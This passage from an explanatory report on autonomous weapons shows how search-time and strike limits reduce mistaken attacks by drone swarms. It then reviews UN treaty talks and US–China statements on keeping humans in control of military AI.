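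Limits can prevent errors as well as help to explain them. Cutting the drones' search from an hour to 15 minutes reduces the expected number of civilian lorries from 40 to 10, and the chance of a mistaken attack from 18 per cent to about 5 per cent. The limit still works without a link if the drone carries its own clock. Someone must also choose the length of the search, and investigators can examine that decision.

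A cap on the number of strikes would help limit the damage from errors that all the drones share. If all six drones mistake a common model of civilian lorry for a military one, they could destroy six civilian lorries. If the swarm has to pause for new approval after the first strike, someone may notice the mistake before the second. But the pause gives real targets time to escape, and it requires a working communications link.

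Limits add little if commanders set them too loosely. A mission covering a whole town for a whole day would satisfy a rule that every mission must have an area and an end time. The reviewers would have to examine how commanders are likely to set the limits as well as whether the software obeys them.

### International talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. According to Just Security, they agreed on a mandate for these talks in 2013 and decided in 2016 to set up a formal group of government experts. The group was still negotiating draft text in 2025. One obstacle is that countries disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Another is that the group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

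The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted a binding ban by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions do not bind countries. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

The United States and China have also discussed human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they discussed AI more broadly. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

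US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, "involved" could mean approving each strike, or approving an area an hour before a swarm attacks a lorry there.
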